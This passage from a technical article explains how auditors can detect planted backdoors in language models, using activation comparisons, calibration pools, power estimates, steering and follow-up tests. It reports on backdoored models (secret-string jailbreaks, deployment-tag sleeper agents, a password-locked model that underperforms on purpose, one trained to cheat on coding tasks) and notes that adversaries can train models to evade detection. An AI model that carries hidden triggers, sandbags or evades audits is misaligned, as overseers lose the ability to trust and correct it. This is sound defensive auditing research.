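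Prompt groups reduce the dilution. A group's residual rises fivefold if all ten of its prompts contain the trigger, and by 40% if only one does. With 19 clean models and 518 groups, a deviation had to exceed about 4.6 to be significant, or a rise of about 51% if the clean models vary by 11% on that group. One triggered prompt in ten would therefore not be detected, but two would be, because they would raise the residual by 80%.

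The same dilution happens within a prompt, because $U(g)$ averages over tokens. If the trigger affects only the last tenth of a prompt's tokens, a fivefold increase on those tokens raises the prompt's average by only 40%. Activation-matched finetuning avoids this by scoring only the last token, and an auditor could calibrate a last-token version of $U$ in the same way.

### Detection results from activation-matched finetuning

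The most extensive evidence on detection comes from Haselhorst and colleagues, who used 518 prompt groups. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

They also wrote separate test prompts that contained the triggers, and near-misses that should not switch the behaviour on. The table gives cosine scores, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

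| Suspect | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak between two passages of Shakespeare | +205.10 | +33.22 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | +204.26 | +3.69 |
| Jailbreak by secret string, second model | +95.06 | +5.94 |
| Jailbreak by secret string, first model | +64.64 | +8.23 |
| Sleeper agent with deployment tag | +14.93 | +6.06 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | +10.38 | +0.47 |
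| Romantic exploitation of distressed users | +7.73 | +0.91 |
| Political slant for federal employees | +6.98 | +3.69 |
| Censorship in Qwen2.5 | +5.01 | −0.25 |
| Censorship in DeepSeek | +0.85 | −0.27 |

The trigger scores for all eight backdoored models, which range from +6.98 to +205, are well above the researchers' threshold of 1.645. The censorship signals are weaker, and DeepSeek's is below the threshold. But the researchers could write the trigger prompts only because they knew the triggers. The scores therefore show how well the comparison works once an auditor has the right prompts, but not how likely the auditor is to find them. An auditor is more likely to come across near-miss prompts, whose scores exceed the threshold for six of the eight backdoors.

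The prompt pool makes the search look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers placed some groups of prompts near triggers. They consider this problem most serious for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The one relevant group, about automated grading, ranked first of 518, but the model's post-training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so any model with that training might stand out on that group.

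Most of the tests also had a closer reference than the auditor has. For the two backdoors that the researchers later tested across families, the original reference was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had trained the backdoors into. For the two secret-string models, the reference was a relative that shared their base. The paper also describes the references for the censorship suspects as relatives, although it describes the Qwen test as pairing the chat model with its own base. All suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

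The cross-family test, in which trigger scores fell to between 3 and 4, comes closest to the running example. The score for how well each ranking placed relevant groups near the top also fell, from between 0.73 and 0.78 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.28. If a calibrated deviation were also between 3 and 4, it would fall below the threshold of 4.6 for 19 clean models, even with the trigger among the prompts. The scales differ, because trigger scores use benign prompts and calibrated deviations use clean models, but the comparison suggests that power could be low at this gap.

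The paper doesn't estimate a false alarm rate for clean models. Its check across suspects can't provide one because nearly all of those suspects contain planted behaviour. Its clean pair, the base and chat versions of Llama 2, can't provide one either, because the paper reports that pair's result for only one group, sensitive Chinese topics, where it was below the benign average.

### Crosscoders and autoencoders trained on differences

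For the feature statistic, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of dictionary: a crosscoder and a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. Kumar tested them on a backdoor that made SmolLM2-360M write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

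Kumar scored each dictionary from 0 to 1 by how well its best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. In the middle of the network, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 with fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and 0 with full fine-tuning.

The 0.40 is the highest score that the design allows. A feature counts as active on the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature can find only a quarter of them. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

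$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40 .$$

Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, which an auditor can't do.

The crosscoder's failure may be less general than it looks. Kumar tested only crosscoders with an L1 penalty and trained them on 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million. The crosscoder did reach 0.235 near the end of the fully fine-tuned network, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues isolated a sleeper agent with a modified crosscoder. Still, the auditor has good reason to try a difference-based dictionary.

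Subtracting activations was meaningful for Kumar's two models because they shared an architecture. For Llama and the suspect, the natural counterpart is to train the autoencoder on the map's residual, which nobody appears to have tested. The autoencoder would then have to represent far more unrelated variation. The difference between Kumar's models was between 0.6% and 5.3% of the activation variance, while ridge maps between the unrelated models of Ognev and colleagues left about 39% unexplained. To find out whether the advantage persists, the auditor would have to plant behaviours in models that differ this much.

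### What a null result can mean

If the suspect stays below the threshold, its prompts may not have come close enough to the trigger, or the effect may have been too small to detect given this gap. The reference may also share the behaviour. *SpecGuard* describes the serious case as one where the draft model has learned the same response to the same trigger, so the two models agree. If Llama and the suspect had both been trained on the same poisoned data, the map could predict the planted behaviour from Llama's activations. A second reference from another developer reduces this risk, unless the poisoned text is in everyone's training data.

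Some behaviours may start only while the model writes its answer. Haselhorst and colleagues still detected models that act on the trigger several tokens into the answer, but they don't know how well their method would detect behaviours that emerge much later. An adversary can also train a model to stay close to a reference on ordinary text.

How much a null result should reassure the auditor depends on the measured power. Suppose that one in ten submitted models contains planted behaviour of the kind tested, and that the false alarm rate is 5%. If the power is 80%, the probability that a model below the threshold contains such behaviour is

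$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\% .$$

With a power of 20%, it is 8.6%, hardly lower than the 10% before the audit. If nobody has measured the power at this gap, the auditor can't do the calculation.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". The auditor can report only that the suspect did not differ from Llama on these prompts more than clean models do, and what share of planted behaviours the same procedure found at this gap. If it found most topic backdoors and no secret strings, the clean result is evidence against a topic backdoor but not against a secret string.

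## Deciding whether an excess is planted

If the suspect crosses the threshold, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that it differs from Llama no more than a clean model with the same gap would. That hypothesis can be false without any planted behaviour, for example because the developer used unusual training data or taught the model to refuse questions that most chat models answer. The excess shows that the suspect is unusual among the models the auditor chose, but it does not identify the cause.

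How often the reason is planted behaviour depends on the power and the false alarm rate. Suppose again that one in ten submitted models contains planted behaviour, with a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among the models above the threshold, the share with planted behaviour is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 64\% .$$

With a power of 20%, the share is 31%. The 5% false positive rate also holds only if clean suspects resemble the clean pool. If most suspects come from small developers with unusual recipes, and 15% of their clean models cross the threshold, the share is 37% even with a power of 80%.

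### Exclusive features in released models

The features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in released models show what genuine differences can look like. They steered the two main political features on 30 prompts each, and Claude 4.1 Opus rated every answer from 1 to 5. Without steering, Qwen3-8B refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Turning up its feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made it defend the government's actions in 1989, while turning the feature down produced a more truthful account. Turning up the American exceptionalism feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed balanced answers into claims of American superiority.

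Steering had almost no effect in the other model. Qwen's answers stayed at the lowest rating for American exceptionalism at every steering strength. The lack of effect is weaker evidence than the effect within each model, because a badly translated feature would also have little effect.

The researchers also checked whether the features were more general than their labels. When they turned up Llama's feature and asked the model to describe Italy, it described the United States instead. Qwen similarly brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries. Each feature therefore seems specific to one country.

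In GPT-OSS-20B, turning down the copyright feature stopped the model from refusing requests for song lyrics and passages from novels, although the model mostly invented the text. Turning the feature up made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about this one beforehand.

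Such clear cases are rare. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive features capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic, whose fellows programme ran the project, warns that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features. Of the 9,262 interpretable exclusive features in the Llama–Qwen comparison, Claude flagged 602 as potentially important, mostly ones for general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. The researchers present five features from this pair that have clear effects when steered. Others had a recognisable subject but no consistent effect, such as a Qwen feature for the origins of COVID-19 and a Llama feature for Native American history.

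Even a clear steering effect doesn't show whether developers trained a behaviour on purpose or the training data produced it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this.

### Intent and the clean pool

Political censorship is the best-studied of these differences, but its causes are still hard to separate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions and found that the Chinese models refused far more often. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain it. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, gives the refusal rates as 30–60% for Chinese models and 0–3% for Western ones. It also notes that AI services in China must register with the state regulator before their public launch,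 which gives developers a motive to train such refusals deliberately.

But similar behaviour can arise without that motive. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Two American companies are unlikely to have planted this, and Chinese-language training text is a more plausible cause. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) notes that the differences between Chinese and American models are only observational, because nobody assigns models to countries at random.

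Even when an auditor knows that a behaviour is deliberate, they still have to decide whether it counts as planted. The definition used so far includes any behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and that appears only under narrow conditions. GPT-OSS's copyright refusals probably meet it. When the researchers asked for a few lines of a Taylor Swift song, the model cited a policy in its written reasoning that required it to refuse. Few auditors would call this a backdoor, so whether GPT-OSS, like Qwen, belongs in the clean pool depends on what the auditor counts as planted.

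| What the auditor is looking for | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret triggers | include | include | include |
| National or political slant | exclude | exclude | include |
| Any trained refusal on a narrow subject | exclude | check first | exclude |

The table covers only this question, and a model can still be unsuitable because of its size or architecture. Llama is a special case in the running example because it is the reference. Its American slant may raise the residual on prompts about the United States, but it does so for the suspect and the clean models alike, which can reduce power on those prompts without causing false alarms.

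The choice of pool can change the result. In the earlier illustration with 19 clean models, the suspect's residual on Chinese politics was 0.46, and the clean models had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The suspect was therefore 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose three of the 19 models are Chinese and scored 0.50 each. Without them, the mean is about 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.03, which puts the suspect 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. An auditor looking for secret triggers should use 1.3, and one looking for political slant should use 3.3.

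The auditor can't exclude the three models from Chinese politics alone, because the test of the largest deviation requires every model's score on every prompt group. Excluding them entirely leaves 16 clean models, too few for a rank test at the 0.05 level. The auditor could instead test Chinese politics separately and run each of the two tests at the 0.025 level, but each would then require at least 39 clean models.

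### Follow-up tests, in order

The auditor should start by repeating the calibration with a reference from another developer, for example by swapping Llama with Ministral from the pool. If the excess persists, its cause is more likely to lie in the suspect, though it could be honest or planted. If the excess disappears, the cause may be something peculiar to Llama, such as its tokenizer, or Ministral may share the suspect's behaviour. If both references give a p-value of 0.05, the auditor can't multiply them to get 0.0025, because the tests use the same suspect and nearly the same clean models, so they aren't independent.

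Next, the auditor retrains any crosscoders or finetuned references with new seeds. A ridge map has no seed, so the auditor refits it on a new sample of text. In either case, the auditor also writes new prompts for the suspicious group. That group ranked first among 518, probably partly by luck, so its deviation will tend to shrink. If the excess returns, that is evidence of a real difference between the models; otherwise, it is evidence of noise. A single feature's failure to return is weaker evidence, because real features can also vanish between seeds.

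The auditor then reads the highest-scoring prompts and features. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their method produces a ranking, which a person still has to interpret. The top prompts may share a format instead of a subject. One suspect they tested was a Gemma 2 model that does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. For this model, the group of multiple-choice prompts scored 12.7 standard deviations above the benign average. An auditor who noticed this could ask the same questions without the answer options and compare the model's accuracy.

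A narrow theme that no ordinary training goal explains suggests planted behaviour. A broad theme, such as dangerous chemicals, suggests a difference in refusals, especially if the reference has a similar feature in its own exclusive partition. Bare numbers and rare formats with nothing else in common suggest a badly fitted map.

Once there is a candidate feature, the auditor can steer the suspect with it in both directions. An auditor who has only the residual could try steering with its average on the suspicious group, minus its average on $n$ tokens of ordinary text:

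$$v_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j .$$

This substitute is untested. The auditor can copy the prompt and rating design of Jiralerspong and Bricken, who included questions about neighbouring subjects and rated the coherence of each answer as well as the behaviour. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

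If steering produces a specific behaviour that the suspect doesn't normally show, the result favours planted behaviour and suggests what a trigger might switch on. If steering only makes the suspect more or less cautious, the result favours ordinary safety training. If the text becomes incoherent, the result favours neither. Steering can also produce behaviour that no prompt would, and the refused sandwich recipe is probably an example, so the auditor still has to observe the behaviour without steering.

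The last step is to test the suspected behaviour on fresh prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for comparing a model with a modified version of itself. One AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models. Another AI model then reads answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each answer fits the hypothesis's description of one model or the other. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by their ranks, then checks whether the scores separate the two models.

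Pope and colleagues correct for the number of hypotheses with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable expected share of false discoveries, here 0.05. The first $k$ hypotheses pass. If an auditor tests five hypotheses and gets p-values of 0.0004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.64, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction would accept only the first.

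On prompts about personality and values, about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning model's outputs. None passed for a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. So the procedure can return an empty list when it finds no difference on those prompts. But if the suspect and reference came from different developers, most hypotheses would probably pass, because the two models would differ in style on almost every prompt.

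It is more informative to compare the suspect's answers with and without the suspected condition, and then do the same for the clean models. Let $r_1$ be the share of answers that show the behaviour when the condition is present, and $r_0$ the share on matched prompts without it. The quantity to test is

$$\Delta = (r_1 - r_0)_{\text{suspect}} - (r_1 - r_0)_{\text{clean}} .$$

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* makes the same kind of comparison between refusals of political and non-political requests. The difference was larger in Chinese models than in American ones, but the result was not statistically significant. To write matched prompts, the auditor can borrow a method from *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which masks the political intent of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses less often. A large $\Delta$ suggests a behaviour tied to the condition,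 while a $\Delta$ near zero suggests a general difference in style or caution.

Even a narrow, strange and repeatable behaviour can be accidental. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts directly in the weights of a Llama 3 model, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. An auditor who didn't know about the edits could easily suspect political manipulation.

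To conclude that someone planted a behaviour, the auditor needs evidence of intent, such as training records or an admission by the developer. The trigger itself can also be evidence. Ordinary training is very unlikely to make a model give harmful answers in response to a long random string, but it could easily make the model behave differently on a subject such as chemistry or Chinese politics.

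### A reporting template

The table below reports an audit of an invented model, Harbour-8B. All of its results are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for Harbour-8B |
|---|---|
| What counts as planted | Undisclosed behaviour that a narrow condition switches on; general caution and national slant do not count |
| Reference | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Pool | 19 chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer; Qwen3-8B included after a test of common origin |
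| Gap | Same width as the reference; 36 layers against 32; 17% of aligned windows not one-to-one, against 10–24% for the pool; training data unknown |
| Frozen settings | Model versions, alignment, layer rule, scaling, fitting text, ridge rule, 518 prompt groups and minimum spread; fingerprint published before scoring |
| p-value | 1/20, or 0.05, for the largest deviation, which was 6.3 on chemical synthesis |
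| False alarms | None on 6 held-out clean models, compatible with a rate of up to 39% |
| Measured power | 16 of 20 planted topic backdoors (95% interval 56–94%); 1 of 20 secret strings (0–25%) |
| Second reference and new samples | Highest of 20 again with Ministral as the reference; excess returned in all five repeats with new fitting text and prompts |
| Reading and steering | Top prompts were ordinary chemistry questions; steering with the average residual made refusals more or less frequent |
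| Fresh prompts | Refused 41% of harmless chemistry questions and 3% of matched cooking questions, against 6% and 2% for clean models, so $\Delta$ is 34 percentage points; four hypotheses about narrower conditions failed after correction |
| Conclusion allowed | Harbour-8B is unusual on chemistry because it refuses too many harmless questions. The audit found no planted behaviour as defined above. It is moderate evidence against other topic backdoors and almost none against secret strings |

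The conclusion would be different if Harbour-8B had answered chemistry questions normally except when the prompt named one manufacturer, because general caution about chemistry would not explain that pattern. The auditor could then report an undisclosed conditional behaviour and ask the developer for the relevant training data, but would need the developer's response before calling the behaviour planted.
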